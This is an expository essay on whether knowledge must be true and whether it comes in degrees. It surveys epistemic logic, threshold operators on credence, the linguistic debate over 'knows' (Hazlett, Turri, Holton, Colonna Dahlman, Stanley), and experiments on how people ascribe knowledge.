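# Must knowledge-like attitudes be true, and can they come in degrees? Factive and non-factive attitudes in formal epistemology

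## Attitudes, truth and degrees

Knowing, believing, hoping and suspecting are propositional attitudes, which are attitudes a person has toward a proposition, something true or false. Philosophers call an attitude factive if a person can have it toward a proposition p only when p is true. Knowledge is the standard example. Nobody knows that Sydney is the capital of Australia, because it isn't. Belief is non-factive, since people can believe p whether or not p is true. Formal epistemology, the part of philosophy that builds mathematical models of what agents know and believe, uses both kinds of attitude. Some of its models also include an attitude that plays much of the role of knowledge but has a numerical threshold and can be held toward a false proposition. These models raise the question of how far an attitude can differ from ordinary knowledge, in truth or in degree, and still play that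 role.

### Three questions about one case

A traveller is 95% confident that her train leaves at 9:10. She has read a timetable and gets to the platform by nine, but the train leaves at 9:40.

At nine o'clock, a traveller with a good timetable is confident that her train will leave at 9:10, but it does not. If knowledge requires truth, she did not know that it would leave then, however good her timetable was. A second traveller, in another town, has the same sort of timetable and the same confidence, and her train does leave at 9:10. The two women may be alike in everything that goes on in their heads, including how confident they are, yet only the second can have known when her train would leave.

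Whether an attitude comes in degrees is a separate question. The traveller's confidence was 95% and could have been 80% or 99%. Most epistemologists think that knowledge does not come in degrees. Pavese (2017), in *Know-How and Gradability*, calls this view absolutism and illustrates it with Fred Dretske's contrast between knowing a fact and being wealthy, which comes in degrees. Gilbert Ryle had argued earlier that a schoolboy can have partial knowledge of the counties of England, if he knows some and not others, but cannot partially know that Sussex is an English county.

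Attitudes also differ in their objects. "She knows that the train leaves at 9:10" relates the traveller to a proposition. "She knows the departure time" relates her to a quantity without specifying its value. Pavese notes that linguists treat such phrases as concealed questions. "Mary learned the capital of Italy" means that Mary learned what the capital of Italy is, and nobody would report this by saying that Mary learned Rome. Likewise, knowing the departure time means knowing what the departure time is.

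### Worlds, operators and credences

Logicians describe an agent by the possibilities she leaves open. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Representations of Belief*, a possible world is a complete specification of only those features of reality that are relevant in a given context. For the traveller, only the departure time is relevant, so three worlds are enough. The train leaves at 9:10 in w1, 9:40 in w2 and 10:10 in w3, and w2 is the actual world. A proposition is the set of worlds in which it is true, so "the train leaves at 9:10" is {w1} and "the train leaves before ten" is {w1, w2}.

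An attitude operator turns a sentence p into a sentence about an agent's attitude to p. K p means "the agent knows that p", and B p means "the agent believes that p". Each operator has its own accessibility relation between worlds. The worlds accessible for knowledge are those compatible with the agent's information, and the worlds accessible for belief are those compatible with what she believes. K p is true at a world exactly when p is true at every world accessible from it for knowledge, and B p follows the same rule with the relation for belief.

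Suppose the traveller's information leaves all three worlds open, but she has settled on 9:10. Then the only world accessible for belief at w2 is w1, so she believes falsely that the train leaves at 9:10. She doesn't know that it leaves at 9:10, because w2 and w3 are accessible for knowledge and the train leaves later in both. She does know that it leaves by 10:10, since that holds in all three worlds.

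The truth axiom, which logicians label T, is the principle K p → p: if the agent knows p, then p. In the models, it corresponds to the condition that every world is accessible from itself. The actual world is then always among those the agent's knowledge leaves open, so whatever holds in all of them holds in the actual one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) motivates the condition through Zoe, who hears a hen in the yard but cannot tell whether there is also a silent dog. Information may or may not help her distinguish the world with a dog from the world without one, but no information could help her distinguish a world from itself. Belief does not have to meet this condition, and in the traveller's model her beliefs rule out w2. Jaakko Hintikka, whose 1962 book founded this kind of semantics, took the failure of T for belief to be the defining difference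 between belief and knowledge, as did Ronald Fagin and three colleagues in a standard 1995 textbook.

Here B stands for outright belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001) describes outright belief as close to a commitment, or to having settled the question, and distinguishes it from thinking that p is probably true. Whether 95% confidence amounts to outright belief is disputed, and the traveller in the model above has both by stipulation.

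The models need numbers to represent confidence itself. A credence is an agent's degree of confidence, which formal epistemologists represent as a probability from 0 to 1. Suppose the traveller has credence 0.95 in w1, 0.04 in w2 and 0.01 in w3. Her credence in a proposition is the sum of her credences in the worlds where it is true, so she has credence 0.95 that the train leaves at 9:10 and 0.99 that it leaves before ten. With the threshold operator B^θ, the formula B^θ p means that the agent's credence in p is at least θ. If p is the proposition that the train leaves at 9:10, then B^0.9 p is true of the traveller but B^0.97 p is false.

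Wang (2026), in *A Dual-Threshold Probabilistic Knowing Value Logic*, defines the same operator and writes it K^θ. The letter B is less misleading, because the definition doesn't tie the probabilities to the actual world. An agent can give a falsehood credence 0.95, or even 1, and the operator will hold. For any fixed θ, the operator holds if the credence reaches θ and fails otherwise. The degrees are in the credence itself and in the series B^0.9, B^0.95, B^0.99, where each operator is at least as hard to satisfy as the one before.

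Describing knowledge of the answer to a question requires two more notions, knowing whether and knowing a value. A person knows whether p if she knows that p or knows that not-p, so someone can know whether a shop is open by knowing that it is shut. Knowing a value extends this from two possible answers to any number. The traveller knows the departure time if there is some particular time at which she knows the train leaves. In the models, this means that the train leaves at the same time in every world compatible with what she knows. The time differs between those worlds, so she does not know it, although she strongly favours one answer.

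### Truth and degrees are independent

Attitudes can be factive or non-factive and graded or ungraded, in all four combinations. The stock examples of factive and graded attitudes, knowledge and credence, happen to cover only two of these, since knowledge is ungraded and credence is non-factive.

| | Ungraded | Graded |
|---|---|---|
| **Factive** | Knowledge as most epistemologists understand it: K p. The traveller knows that the train leaves by 10:10. | True confidence: p is true and credence in p is at least 0.9. The traveller has it toward "the train leaves before ten". |
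| **Non-factive** | Outright belief: B p. The traveller has settled on 9:10, wrongly. | High confidence: B^0.9 p. The traveller has credence 0.95 in 9:10, and the train leaves at 9:40. |

The upper right-hand cell may look odd. Take the condition "p is true and the agent's credence in p is at least 0.9", or p ∧ B^0.9 p in symbols. It obeys the truth axiom trivially, since p is one of its two parts, and it also has an adjustable threshold. The traveller fails the condition for "the train leaves at 9:10", despite her credence of 0.95, because the proposition is false. She meets it for "the train leaves before ten", which is true and has credence 0.99, but she would fail if the threshold rose to 0.995. So an attitude can have a numerical threshold and still require truth, and a logician who gives up the truth axiom needs a reason other than the threshold.

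However, true confidence is not the same as knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on knowledge retells an example from the eighth-century Indian philosopher Dharmottara. People looking for water on a hot day see a mirage and take it for water. When they reach the spot, they happen to find water under a rock. They were confident that there was water there, and they were right, but they did not know it. The example in the table shows that an attitude can be both factive and graded, but it leaves open whether knowledge is both.

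At least one ordinary verb, "regret", seems to be both factive and gradable. Stanley (2005), in *Knowledge Ascriptions and Gradability*, contrasts "regret", which takes degrees, with "know", which does not. The traveller can regret slightly or bitterly that she left home so early, and on the usual view of the verb she can regret it only if she did leave early. These are degrees of feeling, though, and have nothing to do with her evidence.

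### A claim about knowledge and a choice of model

"Non-factive" can describe an English verb, a state of mind or a symbol in a formal language, and evidence about one of these does not necessarily apply to the others.

The traveller might say afterwards, "I knew it left at 9:10, that's why I was there by nine." Hazlett, in *Factive Presupposition and the Truth Condition on Knowledge*, defends an account of "knows" on which that sentence can be literally true. On this account, "S knows p" may be true although p is false, and the usual suggestion that p is true comes from the way people converse. (Many linguists reserve "factive" for verbs that presuppose the truth of what follows and call a verb "veridical" if it entails that truth. As Haziza points out in *How Knowledge Entails Truth*, philosophers mostly use "factive" for the entailment.) Hazlett still accepts, according to the Stanford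 Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Analysis of Knowledge*, that the state of knowledge obtains only if its content is true.

Bricker (2021), in *Knowing Falsely*, makes a bolder claim about the state of knowing itself. He argues that people often know things that are only approximately true and so, strictly speaking, false. This position is called quasi-factivism. If he is right, the truth axiom misdescribes knowledge, regardless of how English speakers use the word "know".

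Neither claim is part of Wang's logic. Its motivating case is a privacy attacker who tries to infer a sensitive attribute of a person, such as a disease category, and comes to give one candidate a high probability. Wang introduces an operator that holds when the probability of exactly one value reaches a threshold above one half, whether or not that value is correct. Wang contrasts this with the standard reading, on which an agent who knows a value has the correct one. The argument for the operator is that a hospital may well want to know when an attacker has settled on a diagnosis, even a wrong one, because publishing a wrong diagnosis also does damage.

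Whether a model should include the truth axiom depends on its purpose. The traveller's credence of 0.95 is enough to explain why she was on the platform by nine, and the actual departure time adds nothing to that explanation. But whether she is right matters a good deal to someone deciding whether to plan their own journey around what she says. A model meant only to explain her behaviour can therefore omit the truth axiom, though its success would not be evidence that anyone knows a falsehood. Equally, a conclusive argument that knowledge requires truth would not refute Wang's theorems. It would be a reason to rename the operator, which the convention of Hintikka and of Fagin and his colleagues would class as a kind of belief.

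### The textbook position and its critics

Kyle (2024), in *Proof That Knowledge Entails Truth*, states the orthodox principle that, necessarily, for every subject s and proposition p, if s knows that p, then p. He traces it at least to Plato's *Meno* and notes that it is an axiom of the standard epistemic logics. The principle does not require anyone to be able to check that p. If a coin lands heads and nobody ever looks, it is still true that it landed heads.

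Until recently hardly anyone denied that knowledge is factive. Bricker looked for earlier dissent and found four instances, all qualified in some way. Hazlett's was about the verb "know". Ilkka Niiniluoto, writing about scientific realism in 1999, looked favourably on a non-factive formulation because the results of science are often not strictly true, but he discussed it only briefly. The third, an objection from false scientific theories credited to Nicholas Maxwell, seems never to have appeared in print. The fourth is Robert Ackermann's *Belief and Knowledge* (1972), which Bricker thinks may be the only real non-factive account in the analytic tradition before the present ones. Its few readers criticised it heavily.

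The newer opposition consists mainly of Bricker and of Wesley Buckwalter and John Turri, who reached similar views independently and published them between 2018 and 2020. Critical examinations of their proposals include Shaffer's *Can Knowledge Really be Non-factive?* (2021). A compromise view holds that "knows" is ambiguous between a factive and a non-factive sense; Kyle attributes it to Savas Tsohatzidis and Roberta Colonna Dahlman, and perhaps to Hazlett. Kyle writes that many epistemologists now reject the orthodox principle, but he cites only about half a dozen, so "many" seems too strong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on knowledge (revised January 2026), most epistemologists still think nobody can know what is false, and Hazlett's diagnosis is deeply controversial. Bricker does not claim to have a conclusive argument.

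Among the opponents of absolutism about degrees, Pavese names Stephen Hetherington, who considers it a dogma, and Ernest Sosa, who has a notion of "knowing full well". More recently, Pallagrosi (2024), in *Knowledge Comes in Degrees*, grants that absolutists can compare people by how many facts they know, as with Ryle's schoolboy, but argues that knowledge in itself can also be better or worse. His argument starts from the role of justification in the traditional analysis of knowledge as justified true belief. Much then depends on how he moves from there to degrees of knowledge, since a whole need not inherit the degrees of its parts. Passing an exam, for example, does not come in degrees, although the marks do. Because the traditional analysis includes truth, the graded knowledge that Pallagrosi derives from it would still be factive. Bricker's proposal, by contrast, drops strict truth and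 does not need degrees of knowledge.

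## Evidence from the word "know"

The usual linguistic argument that knowledge requires truth starts from sentences that sound wrong. "She knows that her train leaves at 9:10, but it doesn't" sounds like a contradiction, but replacing "knows" with "believes" makes it an ordinary remark about a mistaken belief. Hannon, in *‘Knows’ Entails Truth*, adds that people can say "I believe so, but perhaps I am wrong" but not "I know, but perhaps I am wrong". It would also be odd to say that one person knows that Jess is at home while another knows that she is at the office. People who find out they were mistaken generally take back the claim that they knew, saying something like "Well, I guess I didn't really know."

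The truth of p also seems to matter in sentences that do not attribute knowledge to anyone. Hazlett describes two friends watching football. Their neighbour Melissa had promised to join them. If one of them says "She doesn't know that the game's started", or asks whether she knows it, he takes for granted that the game has started. He could say "She doesn't believe that the game's started" without taking this for granted.

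### Entailment and presupposition

One sentence entails another if the first cannot be true unless the second is. "She owns a red bicycle" entails "She owns a bicycle". Entailments normally disappear when the sentence is negated. For example, a woman who doesn't own a red bicycle may not own any bicycle. A presupposition is something a speaker takes for granted, and it tends to remain when the sentence is negated or turned into a question. "The King of France is bald" and "The King of France is not bald" both presuppose that France has a king. So the contradiction in the first group of examples suggests entailment, and Melissa's case suggests presupposition. "She knows that p" could both entail and presuppose p.

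Whether a presupposition supports the truth axiom depends on what presuppositions are. P. F. Strawson held that a sentence with a false presupposition is neither true nor false. If "She knows that p" presupposes p in Strawson's sense, it is true only when p is true, as the axiom requires. But "She doesn't know that p" would then also be true only when p is true. Hazlett points out that truth would then be a condition on ignorance as much as on knowledge, and therefore hardly part of the nature of either.

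Robert Stalnaker proposed instead that presuppositions belong to speakers rather than sentences. On his account, people in a conversation presuppose whatever they mutually take for granted. That someone takes p for granted when she uses "know" does not by itself show that her sentence would be false if p were false. Stalnaker nevertheless thinks that "She knows that p" entails p, and he uses the entailment to explain the presupposition. If someone asserts that Melissa knows that p while p is in dispute, hearers cannot tell whether the main point is about p or about Melissa, so a considerate speaker uses the sentence only where p is already settled.

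L. Jonathan Cohen argued in 1992 that even "She knows that p" doesn't entail p. He reasoned that "She doesn't know that p" and "Does she know that p?" commit the speaker to p without entailing it, so the commitment must come from the act of speaking in all three cases. Hazlett doubts the negation example. An onlooker at a roulette table can correctly say of a gambler, "She doesn't know that it's going to land on 27", even if the ball lands elsewhere, but then the onlooker isn't presupposing that it will land on 27. The question is a better example because it shows that a presupposition can occur without an entailment, though it leaves open whether "She knows that p" has both.

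### Hazlett's examples

Hazlett argues against the entailment from "know" to truth with sentences in which people seem to use "know" properly of something false. His best-known example, adapted from a magazine article, concerns the medical belief that stress causes ulcers, which research in the 1980s overturned by identifying bacterial infection as the cause. A lecturer who said "Everybody knew that stress causes ulcers" in 1975 would presuppose that it does, but a lecturer in 1995 could say the same and then explain that bacteria cause them. In another example, from the film *Titanic*, a character says "Everything he knows is wrong" about a man who trusts that the ship can turn in time to avoid anything large enough to sink it.

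In *The Myth of Factive Verbs* (2010), Hazlett takes such remarks to be literally true. As Hannon summarises the account, "She knows that p" requires at least that she believes p and has epistemic warrant for the belief. A belief has warrant if she formed it in a reliable way, and reliable methods occasionally produce false beliefs.

On this account, hearers infer that p is true through a conversational implicature, which is something a speaker conveys that does not follow from her words. A local who tells a driver that there is a gas station around the corner implies that it is open. Similarly, if a detective asks what the FBI has found out about a bomb and his colleague answers, "They know the bomb was homemade," he will conclude that it was homemade, because she would otherwise have warned him that the FBI was wrong. Speakers can cancel implicatures, as when the local adds that the gas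 station is closed for repairs. The lecturer of 1995 likewise cancels the suggestion that stress causes ulcers.

"I know it's a local train, but it isn't" sounds absurd in any context, and Hazlett has a separate explanation for that. Knowledge requires belief, so the speaker commits herself to believing that the train is local and then denies that it is. G. E. Moore's example, "It's raining, but I don't believe it," is absurd in a similar way without being a contradiction. Hazlett therefore argues that the fair tests are in the third person or the past tense.

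In one past-tense case, newspapers quoted Dakota Meyer, an American marine who survived an ambush in Afghanistan, as saying, "I didn't think I was going to die. I knew I was." The remark is weaker evidence than it looks, because "I was going to die" can be true of a survivor. Turri (2011), in *Mythology of the Factive*, makes this point with a story from the film *Schindler's List*. A thief brought before an emperor knows he's going to die, and the emperor pardons him. The thief may have known that the emperor was about to have him killed, which was true until the emperor changed his mind. Hazlett largely concedes such cases, though he still suspects that Meyer meant to describe knowledge that turned out false.

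### Replies to Hazlett

Turri defended the orthodox view in 2011, some years before he and Buckwalter argued against it. He offers readings of Hazlett's examples on which they are true and "know" is still factive. In the ulcer example, perhaps some people knew that stress caused some ulcers, and the doctors proved that bacteria cause others. In the remark about the *Titanic*, "wrong" may mean unsuited to avoiding an iceberg. Neither reading is very natural. In the same sentence, the magazine tells readers what "actually" causes ulcers, which corrects the earlier belief instead of adding to it. And Hazlett replies that "false" would sound just as good as "wrong".

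Turri's argument from cancellation is stronger. A driver can say "I drove home in rush hour traffic, though happily it was very light," even though rush-hour traffic is usually heavy. But "They know the bomb was homemade, although it wasn't" is a terrible sentence. Turri argues that if "know" merely implicated that the bomb was homemade, the speaker should be able to cancel that implicature as easily as the driver does.

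Hazlett answers that some implicatures resist cancellation in the situation where they arise. In an example he borrows from Matt Weiner, Sarah is standing in a crowded train and tells Alice, who is sprawled across two seats, that she is curious whether it would be physically possible for Alice to make room. Adding "Not that you should make room" does not remove the suggestion that Alice should. But a philosopher interested in free will could ask the same question without suggesting this, and one such context is enough to make the suggestion an implicature. The cancelled version of the bomb example sounds bad because the detectives want to know about the bomb, so a report of what the FBI believes is irrelevant to them.

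But this doesn't cover a variation from Turri, in which two terrorists have infiltrated the police. They built the bomb in a sophisticated facility and arranged for the FBI to form a reliably produced but false belief that it was homemade. One asks whether the FBI has learned anything, and the other replies, "They know the bomb was homemade." The reply still sounds false, although it couldn't mislead either of them and is relevant, since they want to know about the FBI's state of mind. Hazlett suggests that genuine non-factive uses mostly concern conventional wisdom, or things that seemed obvious at the time. That may describe where such uses occur, but it doesn't explain why the terrorists can't use "know" here if its meaning permits falsehood.

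Richard Holton's explanation of the non-factive examples is simpler. A speaker can describe events from a character's point of view, using words that reflect the character's mistake. Holton calls this protagonist projection. "He gave her a diamond ring, but the diamonds turned out to be glass" does not show that diamonds can be made of glass. Hannon explains "The ancients knew the earth was flat" in the same way, and tests the explanation by asking whether the ancients really knew the shape of the earth. The speaker would surely answer no.

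Hazlett objects that the ring sentence works only because speaker and hearer both know that diamonds can't be glass. He thinks it is unclear whether ordinary speakers know that nobody can know a falsehood. Hannon replies that competent speakers may follow a principle without finding it obvious. Few people would find it obvious that they believe everything they know. Yet hardly anyone would say yes if asked whether some children know that Santa Claus exists even though he doesn't. Buckwalter's *Factive Verbs and Protagonist Projection* reports five experiments that favour Holton's explanation.

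Hazlett prefers his theory partly because it avoids treating ordinary talk as false, but Hannon also turns this argument against him. Suppose a man walks past a gorge every morning and has always found that if water is flowing then, it is still flowing in the evening. One morning he sees plenty of water and tells a friend, "I know that it won't be dry." That evening they find it dry. People would say that he thought he knew, and he would probably say so himself. Yet his belief was warranted, and Hazlett's account gives no other reason to deny that he knew. Hazlett can explain why "He thought he knew" suggests that the man was wrong, since a speaker who says only this must have a reason for not saying that he knew. But "He didn't know" would be false on Hazlett's theory if belief and warrant are enough for knowledge. His theory therefore seems to make many everyday denials false, whereas the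 orthodox view only has to treat a few colourful remarks as not literally true.

### Two senses of "know"

Another response accepts both sets of examples. Savas Tsohatzidis argued in 2012 that "know" has a factive sense and a non-factive one. He observed that one can say a president knew something but, because his evidence was unreliable, "didn't really know it". Replacing "know" with "believe" in both places makes the remark contradictory, so he concluded that "know" must change its sense between its two occurrences. The example is not quite to the point, because it concerns bad evidence rather than falsehood, and the president's information could have been true.

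Colonna Dahlman (2017), in *The ambiguity of sapere*, gives more direct evidence from Italian. Speakers of Italian can say, without contradiction, that Gianni *sa* (knows) that Laura lives in Sweden but that it isn't true. One of her tests for ambiguity, from Arnold Zwicky and Jerrold Sadock, relies on the principle that a single use of an ambiguous word can have only one of its senses. For example, "Morton and Oliver tossed down their lunches" cannot mean, except as a joke, that Morton bolted his lunch and Oliver threw his on the floor. Colonna Dahlman judges that a single *sa* likewise cannot be factive for a true belief about the capital of France and non-factive for a false belief about the capital of Sweden, though both readings are possible if the speaker repeats the verb.

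Only the factive sense of *sapere* is possible when a question follows the verb, as in "Gianni knows where Maria lives", or when *benissimo* ("very well") modifies the verb. Italians can also use *sapere* to report what someone has heard, a use with no close English equivalent. Asked when Gianni arrived, an Italian can answer that Maria *sa* that he came at five and Marco *sa* that he came at eight. Colonna Dahlman leaves *sapere* untranslated in her examples because she does not want to draw conclusions about other languages, though her earlier paper, *Did People in the Middle Ages Know that the Earth Was Flat?* (2016), argues for two senses of the English verb.

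Jason Stanley doubts that linguistic evidence could support an ambiguity in "know". He argues that if the word had two senses, some other languages should have a separate word for each, as languages tend to have for the two senses of English "bank". Satta's *A Linguistic Grounding for a Polysemy Theory of ‘Knows’* responds to this argument and defends polysemy, the view that the word has several related senses. The Italian data would not meet Stanley's test, because *sapere* is also one word with both uses. Grammatical differences are a different type of evidence, and they are harder to explain as a speaker's choice of perspective.

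Even so, the two-senses view does little to support the claim that people can know falsehoods. Colonna Dahlman paraphrases the non-factive *sa* as "believes", "is convinced" or "believes that he knows". If she is right, a medieval scholar who "knew" that the earth was flat had a false belief, and "knew" is used here in a second sense that reports belief. The truth axiom would hold for the factive sense and fail for the non-factive one, much as it holds for K and fails for B.

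### "Very well" and "better"

English speakers say that a taxi driver knows the city well, or knows it better than his passengers do. This is knowledge of a thing (*connaître* in French, *kennen* in German), and it comes in degrees. It is less clear whether knowing that something is the case comes in degrees. English speakers don't say that someone "very knows" that the train leaves at 9:10, or knows it "more" than her husband does.

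Stanley's argument in *Knowledge Ascriptions and Gradability* is directed at a version of contextualism, the view that whether "She knows that p" is true can depend on the standards of the person who utters it. Some contextualists modelled "know" on adjectives such as "tall" and "flat". Blome-Tillmann, in *Gradability and Knowledge*, sets out the comparison. A field is flat if its value on a scale of flatness reaches the minimum for the context, and a football pitch and a billiard table have different minimums. Similarly, "She knows that p" would be true in a context C when

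strength of her true belief that p ≥ minimum strength required in C.

The condition resembles "true confidence", p ∧ B^θ p, except that it uses strength instead of credence and its minimum changes with the conversation. Under this condition, "know" would both have a scale and require truth.

Stanley argues that if the meaning of "know" included such a scale, speakers would use it, as they do with other words. They say that one field is flatter than another and that a third is very flat. The verb "regret" also allows such comparisons, and it takes a that-clause, as "know" does. So being a verb that takes a that-clause does not explain why "know" does not allow them. Stanley concludes that its meaning includes no scale.

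Blome-Tillmann accepts this as an objection to the comparison with "flat" but not to contextualism itself. On David Lewis's theory, a person knows that p if her evidence eliminates every possibility in which p is false, except those that people in the context properly ignore. "Know" works much like "all" in "Tom drank all the beer", where context determines which beer is meant. Standards for knowledge can rise as people consider more possibilities, without requiring a scale that "very" could modify.

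The obvious objection to Stanley's data is that people do say "She knows very well that he left". Stanley thinks "very well" adds emphasis there without indicating a degree, as "very much" does in "2 is very much an even number". He notes that one can't normally say "John doesn't know very well that Bush is president", although one can say that John doesn't regret it very much. Dutant (2007), in *The Limited Gradability of "knows"*, disagrees. He cites a sports report in which one pitcher knows "even better than" another that durability matters in his job, which implies that both know it and one knows it better. One can also sensibly ask, "How well do you know that the results can generalize?"

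Dutant, however, suggests that the degrees in "know well" belong to the justification, not to the knowledge. He compares the phrase with "well written". A half-written thesis isn't written, and a well-written thesis is no more completely written than a badly written one, because "well" measures the quality of the writing. Similarly, on his account, to know something well is to know it and have good evidence for it. Words that would measure the knowing itself, such as "much" and "more", can't modify "know" when it takes a that-clause.

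In *Good Knowledge, Bad Knowledge* (2001), Stephen Hetherington argues that one person can have better knowledge of a fact than someone else who also knows it. An engineer who has tested a bridge and a pedestrian who has read a warning sign may both know that it is unsafe, but on Hetherington's theory the engineer knows it better because her evidence is better. He even allows that a true belief without justification might be knowledge of the poorest grade, though every grade requires truth. Dutant and Hetherington can agree about how much evidence the engineer has and about which English sentences describe her. They disagree about whether better evidence improves her knowledge or only makes her better justified in believing something she knows no better than the pedestrian does.

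Grammar does not settle whether knowledge comes in degrees. "Over six feet tall" does not take "very", but height comes in degrees, so an ungraded expression can pick out part of a scale. Even though we cannot say "very knows", then, the state that "know" describes may still come in degrees. Equally, "knows better" does not establish Hetherington's theory, since Dutant's account explains the phrase using only degrees of justification.

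In Italian, *sa benissimo* forces the factive reading, so the phrase that comes closest to grading knowledge of a fact also requires truth. "Regret" may be a less secure example of a factive and gradable verb than it first appeared. Colonna Dahlman argues that "regret" only presupposes its complement, in Stalnaker's pragmatic sense, while the factive sense of "know" also entails it.

More recent work on gradability concerns stress. In *KNOW Evidence?*, Stanton (2024) discusses examples in which the speaker stresses the verb, such as "Mary KNEW that she wasn't going to survive. Fortunately, she was wrong." She compares this with "This guy is tall, but that guy is TALL", where the stress means roughly "very". When a word has no scale, stressing it can make hearers construct a temporary one. For "know", that may be a scale of felt certainty, and a person can feel completely certain of something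 false. Stressed "know" can therefore be both graded and non-factive, but Stanton argues that this shows very little about the unstressed word. Colonna Dahlman had noticed a similar effect in Italian, where a stressed *SA* can mean "is certain". Stanton's account could also explain how the president knew something but didn't *really* know it, without giving "know" a permanent second sense.

### What judgments about words can show

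These arguments rely on judgments that a sentence sounds wrong. As Hazlett points out, such judgments don't show why it sounds wrong, and it may be contradictory, irrelevant or rude. Philosophers therefore have to compare explanations over many cases. The orthodox account of "know" explains the cases better overall, chiefly because of the two terrorists example and everyday denials of knowledge. It needs Holton's device to explain the ulcer example, but English speakers use that device anyway, as the diamond example shows. Hannon would allow philosophers to keep a good theory despite an occasional example it can't explain, as scientists sometimes set aside anomalous data.

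Hazlett wrote in 2010 that philosophers have "every right" to treat knowledge, in their own sense of the word, as factive, provided they stop defending this by appeal to ordinary speech. He never concluded that they should give up the truth condition, but he called for a "divorce" between epistemology and the study of knowledge attributions. Two years later, after Turri's criticisms, he suggested a trial separation instead.

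Turri argued that epistemologists could keep their linguistic evidence even if "knows" turned out to be non-factive. People may say that the ancients knew the earth was flat, but nobody says that some cultures know it's true that the earth is flat. If "knows" and "knows it is true" mean the same, "knows" is factive. If they differ, epistemologists can study "knows it is true" instead.

Separating a philosophical sense of "know" from the ordinary one also creates a problem. If "She knew that it left at 9:10" is literally true in English, then she knew it in the ordinary sense of the word. A philosopher who accepts Hazlett's theory and still denies that anyone can know a falsehood must be using "know" in another sense, and Hannon objects that Hazlett's 2010 paper gives no reason to think that this other sense requires truth. Hazlett's later paper gives one. Some philosophers regard knowledge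 as the achievement of acquiring truth through intellectual ability, and a person who believes something false has not acquired truth. This argument depends on the value of truth, and it would hold whatever linguists discovered about the verb. It would not persuade the historians and sociologists who, as Hazlett notes, study what communities have counted as knowledge and do not need a truth condition.

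Dudley and Vogel, in *Knowledge, the concept KNOW, and the word know* (2023), distinguish the three things in their title. They argue that the word's multiple senses and the effects of conversation make it harder to infer what the concept is like from how people use the word. Stanton raises a practical version of this problem for experiments. A questionnaire prints "know" without showing how to pronounce it, so some participants may imagine it stressed and others may not. She recommends repeating such studies with recordings.

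## Experiments on ascribing knowledge

Hazlett and his critics argued mainly from their own sense of what English speakers would say. Buckwalter tested some of the disputed sentences on other people. He showed them the sentence about stress and ulcers and asked whether the words in bold meant "Everyone thought they knew" or "Everyone really did know". Ziółkowski's *Folk Knowledge Attributions and the Protagonist Projection Hypothesis* reports that only 9% chose "really did know". The rest read the sentence as Holton would, as a description from the point of view of people who were wrong. In another experiment, a biologist consults her notes and tells a colleague that she knows a crab belongs to one species, when it belongs to another. Buckwalter concluded that such uses of "know" are not literal.

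This counts against Hazlett's account, but it does less to distinguish Holton's explanation from the view that "know" has two senses. A reader who took "knew" to mean "were convinced" might still deny that everyone *really* knew, because "really" favours the factive sense. Neither answer would express what she had understood. In *Testing Factivity in Italian*, Colonna Dahlman and van de Weijer (2019) asked people to judge the truth of sentences with *sa* ("knows"). They report that the answers fit the two-senses view and that Hazlett's implicatures cannot explain them.

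Buckwalter's results for other verbs were less clear. One of his sentences described pupils learning in school that the First World War was fought to make the world safe for democracy, when it was really fought for the Western imperial powers. About half the participants said that the pupils "really did learn" this, and participants were similarly split on "realize", although linguists often class both verbs as factive.

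The paraphrase question may also be a poor test. Ziółkowski tried a version of it on 805 people, using Gettier cases, which are stories about justified true beliefs that most philosophers do not count as knowledge, like the belief about water in Dharmottara's example. In one of them, Bob thinks that his friend Jill drives an American car because she has driven a Buick for years. Thieves have since stolen the Buick, and Jill now drives a Pontiac, which is also American. Ziółkowski first asked participants whether Bob knows that Jill drives an American car. He then asked them to choose between saying that Bob really knows this and that he only thinks he knows it. Of those who had first said that Bob knows, 64% now said that he only thinks he knows.

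However, 28% also took it back in a comparison group, which was asked whether Bob knows that Jill has driven a Buick for many years, something the story gives no reason to doubt. Perhaps some people took the second question as a hint that their first answer was wrong, though in three of the five stories hardly anyone in the comparison group changed their mind. A distortion of this size could not have reduced a majority for "really did know" to 9%. But if it affected Buckwalter's participants too, more than half of them may have taken "learn" literally.

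### Approximate answers

The ulcer theory was badly wrong. Buckwalter and Turri (2020), in *Knowledge, Adequacy, and Approximate Truth*, noticed that experiments on knowledge had always compared true beliefs with beliefs that were also badly wrong, such as the belief that a fake stone is a diamond. Nobody had tested answers that were only slightly wrong.

In one of Buckwalter and Turri's stories, Drew, a civil engineer, is designing a structure and needs the length of an existing foundation. After thinking carefully, he uses 9,905 inches. The actual length is 9,910 inches. Some participants read that Drew's figure had to be right to the exact inch, and others that it had to be within ten inches. In two further versions, he uses the correct figure. Buckwalter and Turri wrote four more stories with the same structure, including one about the cost of a ticket, and recruited 829 people in the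 United States, each of whom read one version. They excluded 23 who failed a question about the facts of the story. The others rated their agreement, from 1 to 7, with the statements that the length Drew used was "technically false", that it was "adequate enough to fit", and that "Drew knows the length of the foundation".

A second experiment, with 405 new participants, used only the ticket story and asked them to complete a single sentence about Drew and the cost of the ticket with either "knows" or "only thinks he knows". The second option was meant to identify participants who would otherwise say "knows" merely to describe how things looked to Drew.

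| Drew's answer | Precision required | Mean agreement that he "knows" (experiment 1) | Chose "knows" (experiment 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | Exact | 6.32 | 90% |
| True | Margin allowed | 6.14 | 87% |
| False | Margin allowed | 4.41 | 62% |
| False | Exact | 3.35 | 35% |

When Drew's answer was false but good enough, participants on average leaned slightly towards saying that he knew. Their average rating was above the scale's midpoint of 4 but well below the average for true answers, and the median answer was "slightly agree". When Buckwalter and Turri used participants' own ratings of truth and adequacy to predict their ratings of knowledge, the two had similar weight and together accounted for 58% of the variation. The format of the second experiment probably did not inflate the 62%, since Ziółkowski's comparison groups suggest that offering "thinks he knows" draws some people away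 from "knows".

Buckwalter and Turri think these results provisionally support the view that a false answer can be knowledge if it is close enough for the purpose at hand. They consider the objection that participants were only responding to a cue, because the stories mentioned a margin of error. They reply that participants would then also have called the answer true, but participants tended to ascribe knowledge and deny truth. However, the statement that participants rated contained the word "technically". Someone can agree that it is technically false to say "ten past nine" at nine minutes past, and still think it the right answer to a passer-by who asks the time.

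The wording of the knowledge statement limits the finding more seriously. "Drew knows the length of the foundation" contains a concealed question and doesn't specify what proposition Drew knows. The truth axiom, K p → p, is about propositions. Participants would contradict it only if they said that Drew knows that the foundation is 9,905 inches long, and neither experiment asked about a sentence of that kind. Buckwalter and Turri list as an open question whether people are as ready to say that someone knows a ticket costs a particular amount as that he knows its cost.

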